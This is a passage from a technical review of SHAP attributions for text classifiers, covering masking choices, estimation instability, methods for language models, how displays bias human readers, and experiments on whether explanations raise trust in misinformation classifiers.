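Grouping can also prevent a redundant feature from changing the values of other features. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, adding a feature C that merely duplicated B raised the value of A from 1 to 1.33. If B and C form a group, A keeps its value of 1, and B and C split B's original value of 2 equally. SHAP's documentation presents this as a main benefit of the method. For text, it helps only when the redundant words are neighbours, as in "really, really good", and not when a reviewer writes "superb" in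 the first sentence and again in the last. For linear models, grouping makes no difference because Owen and Shapley values are the same.

### A film review from the documentation

SHAP's *text plot*, a page of the documentation, uses the same kind of classifier to explain a review of a comedy by Mel Brooks. The reviewer calls the film underrated, concedes several faults, and then argues that it is lovable all the same. The base value is −2.171 and the output is 3.633, or about 0.10 and 0.97 as probabilities. The largest contributions are:

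| Passage | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| But | +2.490 |
| lovable | +2.385 |
| impressive | +2.222 |
| is (before "truly impressive") | +1.676 |
| still, | +1.319 |
| Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either. | +0.977 |
| three other positive passages | +1.085 |
| society | −0.958 |
| Many of the jokes fall flat. | −0.775 |
| this film | −0.684 |
| Sure, its flawed. It does not give a realistic view of homelessness | −0.627 |
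| twelve other negative passages | −3.305 |

The positive passages add up to +12.154 and the negative ones to −6.349. Their sum, +5.805, equals the output minus the base value, as local accuracy requires.

Two words that express no opinion, "But" and "is", have the highest and fourth-highest values, well ahead of "truly" (−0.004) and "very" (+0.083). The value of "But" makes some sense because the word marks the point where the reviewer turns from complaints to praise. A review on another SHAP page, *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, supports this reading. In that review, "but" introduces a complaint after some praise and has a value of −1.739, the most negative in the text. There is no obvious reason why "is" ranks so high, or why the opening sentence, which calls the film "easily the most underrated" in the director's work, contributes −0.70 in total.

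A person looking at these colours cannot tell whether the classifier responds to "is" or whether the number is an artefact of the calculation. The documentation used a faster setting that measures each part only while everything else is visible. Contributions measured this way do not add up to the total, so the software spreads the remainder evenly over the tokens of each group. The resulting values are not the averages that the default setting returns.

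Several passages in the table appear as single blocks. According to the documentation, either the explainer never split the passage or the plotting software merged tokens that strongly affect one another's contributions. The display does not show which happened. The block that begins "Sure, its flawed" has 15 tokens and a single value of −0.627, so a reader cannot tell whether that value comes from "flawed" or from the lack of realism. In another review on the same page, a block of 82 tokens has a single value of +1.306.

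The scale of the output can also change which word ranks as most influential. SHAP's sentiment page explains the review with the negative "but" in both probabilities and log-odds, using the same text, classifier and masking. In probabilities, "Worth" has the largest absolute value (0.164, against −0.114 for "but"). In log-odds, "but" does (−1.739, against 1.247 for "Worth"). An experimenter who colours only the most influential word would therefore show participants a word of praise if using probabilities, but the negative "but" if using log-odds.

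### What masking does to a text

All these values depend on how the classifier scores texts with missing words. BERT and similar models first learn to guess a few words per text that have been replaced with mask tokens. Developers then train the classifier on reviews without mask tokens, but SHAP requires it to score reviews in which half or all of the words are masked.

In the sentence about the great movie, the value of −1.00 for "if you have no taste" is the average of +0.33 and −2.34. The −2.34 comes from a copy in which five mask tokens stand in front of that clause. A film-review classifier would not normally receive such a text, but this copy makes the clause's value negative.

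Lundberg and Lee define the expected output as an average over many ways of filling in the hidden features. For tables, SHAP approximates this by filling hidden cells with values from up to 100 rows of other data and averaging the outputs. For text, according to the SHAP documentation, the masker (the component that hides tokens) returns a single version and does no averaging. It replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with three dots if there isn't one, and it can replace a run of hidden tokens with a single placeholder.

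SHAP's sentiment page shows how much the placeholder can matter. It hides the words "like this" in the sentence "I like this movie." in two ways:

| Text | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I like this movie. | 5.16 | 0.994 |
| "like this" replaced by two mask tokens | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| "like this" replaced by one set of three dots | 4.22 | 0.985 |

Hiding the two words lowers the model's score by 4.56 units with the first placeholder and 0.94 with the second, so they account for most of the prediction by the first measure but hardly matter by the second. This example does not show how large the effect usually is, because it covers only one sentence and the two versions differ in the number of placeholders as well as their form.

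The base value varies between texts too, because it is the score of a text made up only of placeholders. For the four reviews on the SHAP text-plot page, it ranges from −2.18 to −0.72 with the same classifier, or from 0.10 to 0.33 in probability. The number of placeholders is a likely cause, since one review is much longer than the others and has the highest base value. SHAP can therefore divide different totals among the words of two reviews that have the same output.

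Researchers have not settled on one placeholder. *More Than Words* (2021) uses the token that stands for unknown words. Yang, Yin and colleagues, in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), use the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length, and describe this as common practice. Experimenters who report only that they showed participants "SHAP values" therefore omit the choice of placeholder, which could have changed the colours participants saw.

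### Faster estimates

Methods that sample coalitions at random have a further problem. Yang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP, the regression method, five times on each of 500 restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed, which determines the coalitions it draws. They then compared how the runs ranked the tokens of a review:

| Sampled coalitions | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
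|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

With 200 coalitions, a number other researchers had often used, two explanations of the same prediction shared on average only one of their five most important tokens. The rankings were less stable for longer texts, with a marked drop already at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and that a small sample easily misses the combinations that reveal this effect.

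The library's tree-based explainer does not draw coalitions at random, so this instability does not affect it in the same way, and repeating the calculation gives practically the same values. These values can still be misleading if the groups are unsuitable, and repetition will not reveal that.

To avoid the long calculation, Yang and colleagues trained a separate BERT model to predict the values directly from the text, an approach called amortization. They trained it on reliable values for thousands of texts, calculated by adding the tokens in 25 random orders per text. For a new review, the model needs less than 50 milliseconds and no further runs of the classifier. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference values for restaurant reviews, compared with 0.24 for Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions and 0.51 with 2,000. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from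 another, its correlation was only 0.42, compared with 0.60 for Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions.

Training the predictor first requires a lot of computing. About 5,000 restaurant reviews were enough, but computing their reference values at the measured 184 seconds each takes about 255 hours, and every new classifier needs its own set of values. The predictor also explains a text without testing the classifier on altered copies of it, so it can learn that "delicious" usually matters but may miss a rare word that decides a particular case. Yang and colleagues propose correcting the prediction with a few sampled orders. With five orders, the correlation for restaurant reviews rose to 0.71, but five orders without any predictor already gave 0.69, so most of the predictor's benefit disappears with even a little sampling.

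Some later trained explainers do not estimate Shapley values. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains a network to produce, in one pass, a mask marking the relevant tokens. The method comes from image recognition, where software can darken a pixel by any amount. A token is either present or absent, so the method needed changes before the network could learn from partial masks. Its output highlights words much as SHAP does, but the numbers are not shares of the classifier's score and lack the guarantees that Lundberg and Lee proved.

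### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text without special training if the user gives it an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The model answers in words, but SHAP requires a number for each masked version of the text. The simplest solution is to use the probability that the model assigns to "positive" as the next token. The calculation is then the same as for an ordinary classifier, as long as the model's provider reveals that probability. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) extends this to longer outputs by using the probability of a whole generated answer.

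In *SyntaxShap* (2024), Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady explained next-token probabilities for GPT-2 and the more capable Mistral 7B. Their method, also called SyntaxShap, uses grammar to choose the coalitions. A parser arranges the sentence in a tree, usually with the main verb at the top, and a word can join a coalition only in ways that respect the tree's levels. This reduces the number of model runs, but the values no longer add up to the output.

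To compare methods, they kept the half of each sentence that a method ranked highest and measured how far the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens changed. Lower scores are better, and the ranges cover three collections of sentences:

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.57–0.71 | 0.50–0.58 |
| SHAP's tree-based explainer | 0.60–0.71 | 0.46–0.55 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.59–0.76 | 0.24–0.26 |
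| SyntaxShap | 0.50–0.64 | 0.27–0.36 |

For Mistral 7B, SHAP's usual explainer for text did no better than a random ranking. The relevance of this result to classifiers is uncertain, because the next word of a sentence often depends on the last few words, while the classification of a review can depend on any part of it. The test also runs the models on sentences with half their words missing, so it has the same weakness as the methods it evaluates. Removing one word at a time, the simplest method, did best for GPT-2 but no better than chance for Mistral 7B, so the ranking of methods on one model is evidently a poor guide to their ranking on another.

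Another option is to ask the model for a probability. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 21 facts about a loan application, and the model wrote the probability of repayment. To hide a fact, the software replaced it with the corresponding values from five typical applications and averaged the results, so the model always received a complete form. This avoids the gaps that masking leaves in ordinary prose, but it works only because a loan application has fixed fields.

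AlMarri and colleagues reduced the computation by using a version of SHAP that adds the facts in four random orders. They estimate that it needs about 440 runs per application, compared with 2,205 for Kernel SHAP, so explaining 250 applications still took about 110,000 runs per model. They also asked the models which facts raised or lowered the chance of repayment, and the answers often differed from the SHAP values. SHAP alone cannot resolve these differences because it explains the probability the model wrote down, which may not match the probability the model assigns to the label internally.

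### Comparing generated answers

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes parts of a prompt, runs the model on what is left, and compares the new answer with the answer to the full prompt, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. It measures similarity by counting the words in both answers, giving rare words more weight. The similarity is 1 when the weighted counts match and 0 when the answers share no words. A part of the prompt is important if answers are more similar to the original when that part is present.

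For a one-word verdict, the similarity is 1 if the verdict stays the same and 0 if it changes, so TokenSHAP measures which words keep the verdict unchanged. It cannot measure a drop in the model's certainty. For longer answers, counting words is a crude measure of meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" score as very similar, while two correct answers in different words can score close to 0.

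The result is also not quite a Shapley value, because Horovicz and Goldshmidt omit the Shapley formula's weights for coalition size. They simply subtract the average similarity without a token from the average similarity with it. Applied to all eight combinations of "superb", "moving" and "funny", this procedure gives each word 1/2 instead of 1/3, so the values add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The method then rescales the values, which corrects the total but does not generally produce Shapley values.

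Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts, which a good method should give little importance. The original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones on average. But when the scores were assigned at random, the gap was 0.017 instead of about 0, so about half of the apparent success is within the range of chance. Their abstract also reports better agreement with human judgments, but they collected no such judgments in either of the paper's two experiments.

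### Random outputs

Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. But the Shapley formula requires each coalition to have one fixed value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when this value varies.

With two words, a and b, the value of a includes half of v(a), the output when only a is visible, and the value of b includes minus half of v(a). These terms cancel in the sum of the two values. But if the software runs the model separately for each term and gets 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second, 0.1 remains, and the values no longer add up as local accuracy requires.

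Naudot and colleagues compare several remedies. One is to store the model's first answer for each coalition and reuse it. This restores local accuracy and, for ten words or phrases, reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024, but users see only one set of numbers and may think the model is more consistent than it is. Another is to run each coalition several times and average the results. This gives steadier values, but it does not completely remove the remainder and it multiplies the computation.

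A faster variant considers only a few neighbouring parts at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt visible. With ten parts and a window of three, it needs about 64 model runs. But the values no longer sum to the total change in the model's output, and two parts with identical effects can receive different values depending on their position.

Naudot and colleagues tried the methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The method that used stored answers gave results closest to the full calculation, the method that removed one symptom at a time fluctuated most, and the window method was in between. They present this test as an illustration of their theory, and the full calculation they used as the standard was also subject to chance.

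The remedies deal with randomness but don't settle what the number should measure. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar write in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) that they know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for language models, especially for open-ended generation. In their view, attribution methods suit tasks with a fixed format, such as classification, and researchers have merely adapted them to free text. The objection is strong for TokenSHAP and similar methods, because an essay has no single score to divide among the words of the prompt, and a different measure of similarity would lead to different values. It is much weaker when a language model chooses between "positive" and "negative" and its probability for each label is available, because there is then a definite quantity to distribute.

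For open-ended answers, Rauba and colleagues use a statistical test instead of Shapley values. They replace one word of the prompt at a time with close synonyms, collect many answers to each version, and test whether the answers differ by more than chance. In their example of a patient with heart failure, none of the five words with the largest effects passed the test. Without the test, a display that ranked and coloured these words would have drawn attention to differences that may be noise.

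## How attributions are displayed to participants

Experimenters can show participants the same SHAP values as coloured text, a bar chart or a few highlighted words, and the choice can affect what participants conclude about the classifier.

### One set of values, many stimuli

SHAP's page on text plots includes a long review of the film *Life Stinks*, which the reviewer calls one of Mel Brooks' "observant" films. The classifier nevertheless gives the review only a 2 percent probability of being positive, and "Stinks" has the value largest in magnitude, −2.169. A participant who sees the values as coloured text can tell that the word belongs to the title and may suspect that the classifier mistook the title for criticism. The same participant would probably conclude that the reviewer had insulted the film if shown a bar chart, which lists "Stinks" without the words around it.

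SHAP's force plot is a single bar in which red sections push the score up and blue sections push it down. It arranges passages by the size of their attributions instead of in reading order, which is a drawback, but it shows those sizes more precisely than colours can. SHAP places the bar above the coloured text, and pointing at a passage in one underlines it in the other. Participants who get only a screenshot of the coloured text don't have this link. They also can't click to see the numbers, which are hidden by default, so they have to judge every value from its shade.

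People can also understand some charts of the same values better than others. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six designs from popular tools, including the force plot and SHAP's waterfall plot, which gives each feature its own row. The values and feature order were the same in every design. For biased models, the paper reports that trust was lower when comprehension was higher. The predictions being explained did not concern text, so the study cannot show which design suits a film review.

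Experimenters often show only the strongest words (ten in a later experiment with LIME). This makes the display easier to read but can hide all the evidence on one side. In the review analysed in the previous section, the six largest contributions are all positive. Someone who saw only those would think nothing counted against the film, although many passages did.

Some displays leave out the sign and show only how strongly each word mattered. In the *Life Stinks* review, a passage about the film's "tender side" has a value of +1.915. Without signs, it would look almost as important as "Stinks", and a participant who knew that the classifier's prediction was negative might conclude that both had contributed to it.

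Signed displays need a legend, because tools assign colours differently. SHAP's text plot shows words that raise the explained score in red and words that lower it in blue. Argilla, a tool for labelling data, shows words that support the predicted label in blue and words that count against it in red. If SHAP explains the score for "positive", the two tools' colours match on reviews classified as negative but are reversed on those classified as positive. Someone used to one tool could therefore misread the other on reviews classified as positive without noticing.

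SHAP also lets the user set the threshold for merging tokens into blocks, so two experimenters can show different blocks from the same values. A participant may assume that every word in a coloured block matters. Participants may also misread the label "1.306 / 82", on the 82-token block mentioned in the previous section, as a score out of 82. Experimenters can also highlight whole sentences, which a later section compares with highlighting words.

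Colour scaling affects comparisons between texts. When SHAP plots a single text, the largest value in that text sets the strongest colour. A passage with a value of 1.3 in one review can therefore look as intense as a word with a value of 2.5 in another, and participants who see the reviews one after the other could infer that both influenced the classifier equally. When SHAP plots several texts together, it uses a common scale. The passage would then look about half as intense as the word, but a text with only small values might look as though no word mattered.

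Experimenters have to decide whether to show participants the classifier's prediction. SHAP's text plot prints the output above the text, so experimenters must remove it if they want participants to predict it. Signed colours can still reveal the answer, because someone who sees far more red than blue can answer "positive" without knowing why the classifier reacted to those words. Unsigned colours reveal less, but they don't show which class the words support.

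### How people read shaded words

Even if the experimenter has made all these choices well, people may read the same shade differently on different words. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 50 crowdworkers, who believed they were looking at a program that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red, and after each sentence rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the program.

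Schuff and colleagues set the shades at random instead of taking them from a model, so the shades had no systematic connection with the length or meaning of the words. If longer words received higher ratings at the same shade, the difference must have come from the readers. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each property on the 7,500 ratings, holding the other properties constant and accounting for some people giving higher ratings than others.

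Shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But at the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences, and a word's rating depended on how its shade ranked among the others in the sentence.

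The comments suggest that some participants rated what they themselves considered important. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they saw no reason for a full stop to matter. This is a serious problem for anyone using attributions to find faults in a classifier, since reliance on punctuation is the kind of fault an explanation should reveal.

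Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking program. Word length, sentence length and order again affected ratings, and capitalised words also received higher ratings. A third experiment, with 60 people and English reviews, used real attributions from integrated gradients, which uses the model's gradients instead of masking words. Sentence length, order and sentiment had no significant effect. Of these distortions, only word length appeared in all three experiments.

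The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with bars separate from the words, and 50 with shades adjusted to cancel the distortions found in the first experiment. The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted shades removed the effect of order but distorted the ratings of long and short words in a new way. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects. Bars are therefore a better choice when an experiment depends on people comparing the sizes of attributions, provided the bars stay next to the text so that a word like "Stinks" keeps its context.

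None of these experiments used SHAP, but Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) did in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They tested whether the shading of one word changes how important the next word seems. In "New York", a dark "New" might make "York" seem more important than its own shade implies. Participants rated the importance of one word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences. The researchers analysed the ratings of 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP values for BART, a language model used as a fact-checker. They divided all the SHAP values by the largest one, 0.405, to cover the full range of shades.

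With random shades, a word's rating moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside a darker one. With SHAP values, only one of the four effects was statistically significant, that of the word on the right within a phrase. Ratings of faintly shaded words moved towards this neighbour's shade, while ratings of moderately shaded words moved away from it.

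Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the patterns differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random shades do not. The smaller group may also have made weaker effects harder to detect. The result supports the claim that neighbouring words can influence how people read SHAP displays, but it does not reliably predict the direction of that influence. Word length and order again affected the ratings of SHAP displays. The paper's main text also lists capitalisation, but the detailed results give it a p-value of 0.71, which is no evidence of an effect.

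Both papers collected ratings of single words on a seven-point scale, and these ratings have no correct answer. The papers do not show how often a misread shade leads someone to a wrong conclusion about the classifier. Jacovi and colleagues describe their result as proof that such influences exist in one plausible setting, and they advise designers to test their own displays.

### Labels in right-to-left scripts

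Readers of Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew may be unable to identify the words in a SHAP chart. SHAP passes the labels to Matplotlib, a Python drawing library. Before version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, Matplotlib placed the letters of these languages in the wrong order and left Arabic letters unjoined. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, measured the problem with 200 words per language, taken from explanations of classifiers for hate speech and offensive language.

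They drew each word as a chart label, ran a text-recognition program on the image and compared its output with the original. The character error rate is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the word. A rate of 0 means perfect recognition, and a rate near 1 means that almost no characters were recognized correctly. The workaround in the table, a common one, puts the letters in visual order and substitutes ready-joined forms before Matplotlib draws them.

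| | Default, version 3.10.8 | Workaround, version 3.10.8 | Default, version 3.11.0 | Workaround, version 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The SHAP values were correct throughout, and only the labels were drawn incorrectly. The workaround never helped with Urdu, because the font for its sloping Nastaliq style does not contain the ready-joined letter forms. With the newer version of Matplotlib, the workaround fails without an error message for all four languages, because the library reverses letters that the workaround has already reversed. Zia and Malik's software draws the labels correctly with both versions, although the charts still run from left to right. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition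 program, which made about as many mistakes, or more, on larger, correctly drawn words.

Zia and Malik did not test any readers. The program scores a reversed Hebrew word as almost entirely wrong, but a patient person could decipher it because Hebrew letters do not join. The study covered eight kinds of chart but not SHAP's coloured text. Still, an experimenter who showed Urdu speakers the default charts before the update could easily have blamed SHAP for a failure of the drawing software.

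### Adding an explanation in words

A word can puzzle people even when it is legible and correctly shaded. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines words in product reviews that seem to predict the wrong sentiment. For example, "problems" can indicate a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" can indicate a negative review because people mainly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

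Qu and colleagues took the words from the coefficients of logistic regression classifiers, not from SHAP values. These classifiers give each word the same weight in every review. SHAP values for such a classifier would follow those weights, so a SHAP display would also colour "problems" as praise, even in a complaint about problems with a pump.

Each of 300 crowdworkers judged four words in one of six conditions. One group had no help. The other groups each saw one of five aids: a pie chart showing how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, example reviews, typical phrases, the pie chart with the examples, or the pie chart with the phrases. Participants decided which sentiment the word indicated and whether the system should treat it as strong evidence. They also described situations in which a reviewer would use the word in that sense.

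Without help, participants chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart alone led to more correct answers to both questions, but it did not significantly improve participants' descriptions of how reviewers use the word, or their ratings of how understandable, helpful and trustworthy the system was. The phrases and the pie chart together improved all of these. No form of help made participants more confident in their answers.

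The correct answers are weak evidence of understanding, because the pie chart practically shows the sentiment. The right answer to the question about strong evidence was always yes, so any display that persuaded people to accept the system's prediction would have scored well. The descriptions are a better test, and the pie chart failed it. Qu and colleagues themselves warn that numerical evidence alone may lead people to accept a prediction without knowing the reason for it.

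Most research on putting SHAP values into words has collected only ratings. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, compared three explanations of a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. The first was a SHAP chart alone. The second added a text that ChatGPT wrote when asked simply to explain the chart. For the third, ChatGPT also received descriptions of the blood tests and the purpose of the model. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood each version, from 1 to 5:

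| | Chart alone | With generic text | With contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Even with the contextual text, the laypeople's average was barely above the middle of the scale. Nobody checked whether the participants had understood the model, and seven people are too few for firm conclusions. The text may also have seemed clearer because it contained more information than the SHAP values did. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that a high enzyme level was "possibly due to alcohol use", although the model had no information about alcohol. A reader could find this helpful but wrongly conclude that the model had used information about alcohol.

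Other comparisons had similar results and the same limitation. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated SHAP's usual bar charts and word heatmaps below all the new formats, and preferred charts that grouped the evidence by symptom and came with a written summary. Non-experts in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) found written stories more accessible and coherent than SHAP plots. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, some experts found the SHAP plot confusing, and one preferred written text. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) added a language model that describes SHAP scores for text, but only after collecting their 20 users' ratings.

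In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) measured prediction accuracy as well as ratings, but used integrated gradients instead of SHAP. Ten people trained in computational linguistics predicted how a classifier had labelled film reviews and news items. Each text came with a coloured heatmap, a selection of important words, sentences built from a template or an explanation by GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 explanations led to the most accurate predictions on average and received the highest ratings. But participants were already right 91 percent of the time with heatmaps, and no condition showed the text alone, so it is unclear how much any of the formats helped.

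GPT-3.5 also misreported the attributions. In one explanation it named "group" and "growth" as important, though their scores were among the lowest in the text. In a questionnaire, participants particularly valued its summaries and the links it drew between words and topics, neither of which comes from the attributions. A fluent explanation can help people guess the label by interpreting the text for them, even when it is wrong about which words the classifier relied on.

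## Trust in a classifier of COVID-19 claims

Developers often add explanations to a classifier hoping that people will trust it more. Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Combat COVID-19 Infodemic Using Explainable Natural Language Processing Models*, found that SHAP explanations raised trust in a classifier that labels claims about COVID-19 as true or false. But more trust is an improvement only where it is warranted, and their experiment could not show whether people got better at telling the classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones.

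### A classifier that judges wording

By April 2020, Ayoub and colleagues had collected 984 sentences about COVID-19, 575 true and 409 false, from health authorities, news organisations and fact-checking sites. They doubled the collection by translating each sentence into German and back, which changed phrases such as "Consuming boiled ginger" to "Eating cooked ginger". They trained BERT on these sentences, then trained a smaller model to imitate it. They call the result DistilBERT with logistic regression. Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

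This classifier labeled 97.2 percent of the sentences correctly in cross-validation, which tests each part of the data with a model trained on the rest. Without the translated copies, it labeled 82.9 percent correctly. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the paper does not mention keeping a sentence and its copy on the same side of the split. The classifier may therefore have been tested on versions of sentences it was trained on, which would inflate its accuracy. On a separate collection of 8,560 claims without translated copies, it labeled 93.8 percent correctly.

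The classifier learns which wordings are typical of true and false claims, and it cannot look anything up. Those wordings may have little to do with the facts. Of the paper's four examples of true claims, three deny a myth, such as the idea that gargling salt water gets rid of the virus. A classifier trained on many such sentences could learn that denials tend to be true.

It is also unclear how Ayoub and colleagues calculated the SHAP values. They give the formula for a linear model,

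φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where βᵢ is the weight of word i, xᵢ is its value in the text and E[xᵢ] is its average value. But they write that they used TreeSHAP, which, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality Without Usefulness*, computes exact SHAP values for models built from decision trees. Logistic regression contains no trees.

The paper's two worked examples add to the doubt. "Help" is listed among the words contributing to a 0.99 probability that one claim was true and to a 0.02 probability that another was. Under the linear formula, a word pushes the probability in the same direction in every claim that contains it. Either "help" worked against one of the two verdicts or the values came from some other calculation. Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore have to guess which explanations to show.

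### Three groups, two questions

Ayoub and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned 100 to each of three groups. Everyone saw ten claims, five true and five false. The control group saw each claim with the classifier's verdict. The second group also saw a SHAP force plot, in which red stood for "true" and blue for "false". The third group saw all of this plus the source of the claim and evidence the researchers had gathered by hand.

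Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each prediction and how willing they were to share the claim with friends or family. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check at the end, which left 84 in the control group and 80 in each of the other groups.

They compared the groups with F tests. F is large when the group averages differ by more than we would expect from the variation among people within a group, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the conditions made no difference.

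| | All claims | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the prediction | F(2,241) = 5.628, p = .004 | F = 2.158, p = .118 | F = 7.984, p < .001 |
| Willingness to share | F(2,241) = 10.730, p < .001 | F = 6.208, p = .002 | F = 11.918, p < .001 |

Trust was higher than in the control group both with SHAP (p = .031) and with SHAP plus evidence (p = .005). Willingness to share was also higher in both groups. Adding the source and evidence to the SHAP plot made no significant difference to either rating. The effects were modest. Based on the F values, the conditions account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust and 8 percent in willingness to share.

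Even this modest rise in trust may not be due to the SHAP values. The force plot also showed the predicted probability, which the control group did not see, and a figure such as 0.02 makes a verdict of "false" look nearly certain. Both questions also began with "Based on the given explanation", even for the control group, which had been given none and might well have chosen lower numbers for that reason.

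The experiment also had no sham explanation, so any impressive chart might have had the same effect. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found such an effect in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They asked 83 people whether each of eight candidates would pass the American bar exam, and showed them the predictions of a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Some participants also saw accuracy figures, and others saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct but did not show how the model made its predictions.

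Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. They also trusted it more than those who saw least, and a larger share of their mistakes came from following it (89.3 against 75.3 percent). Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which could have exposed the model's use of race and gender, so these results are not evidence against SHAP. But they do make a rise in trust after adding a chart weak evidence that people understood the chart.

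Comments from the COVID-19 experiment give this doubt some support. Ayoub and colleagues quote one participant, "The predictions confirm my beliefs", as evidence that SHAP worked. But the participant gives agreement with the verdict as the reason for trust and doesn't mention the explanation. Some participants found it confusing to judge a prediction from individual words.

### False claims and wrong predictions

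Half of the claims were false, but that does not mean half of the predictions were wrong, because the classifier is right when it labels a false claim as false. People should trust it in those cases, so only wrong predictions can show whether they trust it too much.

Ayoub and colleagues do not report whether any of the ten predictions were wrong. They chose the claims at random from their own collection, and a classifier that is right 97.2 percent of the time has about a three in four chance of getting ten random claims all correct. If all ten were correct, a participant who trusted every prediction would have been right every time. The cross-validation implies that the classifier mislabeled about 55 sentences, and the researchers could have deliberately included several of them.

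Ayoub and colleagues' experiment does not show that SHAP improved trust more for false claims than for true ones, though the effects might still differ. They argue that the effects differed because SHAP's effect was significant only for the false claims, but one result can fall just within the threshold for significance and another just outside it. The proper test is for an interaction, meaning that the effect of the explanation depends on whether the claim is true. They ran this test and found no interaction.

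The sharing results are harder to reconcile with the aim of fighting misinformation. Participants became more willing to share false claims as well as true ones. The paper gives no separate averages for the false claims, but the overall average could hardly have risen if people had become much less willing to share the false half. The truth of a claim had no significant main effect, so participants were not measurably more willing to share true claims than false ones, even though each came with a verdict. Some may have wanted to share a false claim as a warning, together with the classifier's verdict, but the question did not distinguish this from spreading the claim as fact.

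*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* uses a more suitable measure, discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones. In one of its experiments, participants first rated the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19. This reminder nearly tripled their discernment. An explanation that makes people more willing to share true and false headlines by the same amount does not change their discernment.

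### A heatmap that lowered agreement

Another experiment on fake news had the opposite result. Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, asked people to go through a queue of news stories, half of them fake, and share 12 that they thought were true. In most conditions, participants could click to see an assistant's prediction. The researchers arranged the queue so that the assistant was 75 percent accurate for everyone.

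One group saw predictions without explanations. Another also saw a heatmap of keywords in the headline and related articles, based on attention weights, which a neural network calculates to decide how much each word counts when it combines them. A third group saw how much each article and source had mattered, and a fourth saw both kinds of explanation. Afterwards, participants estimated how often the assistant had been right:

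| Explanation | Estimated accuracy | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.05% | about 0.70 |
| Keyword heatmap | 45.55% | 0.51 |
| Articles and sources | 58.70% | about 0.70 |
| Both | 50.38% | about 0.70 |

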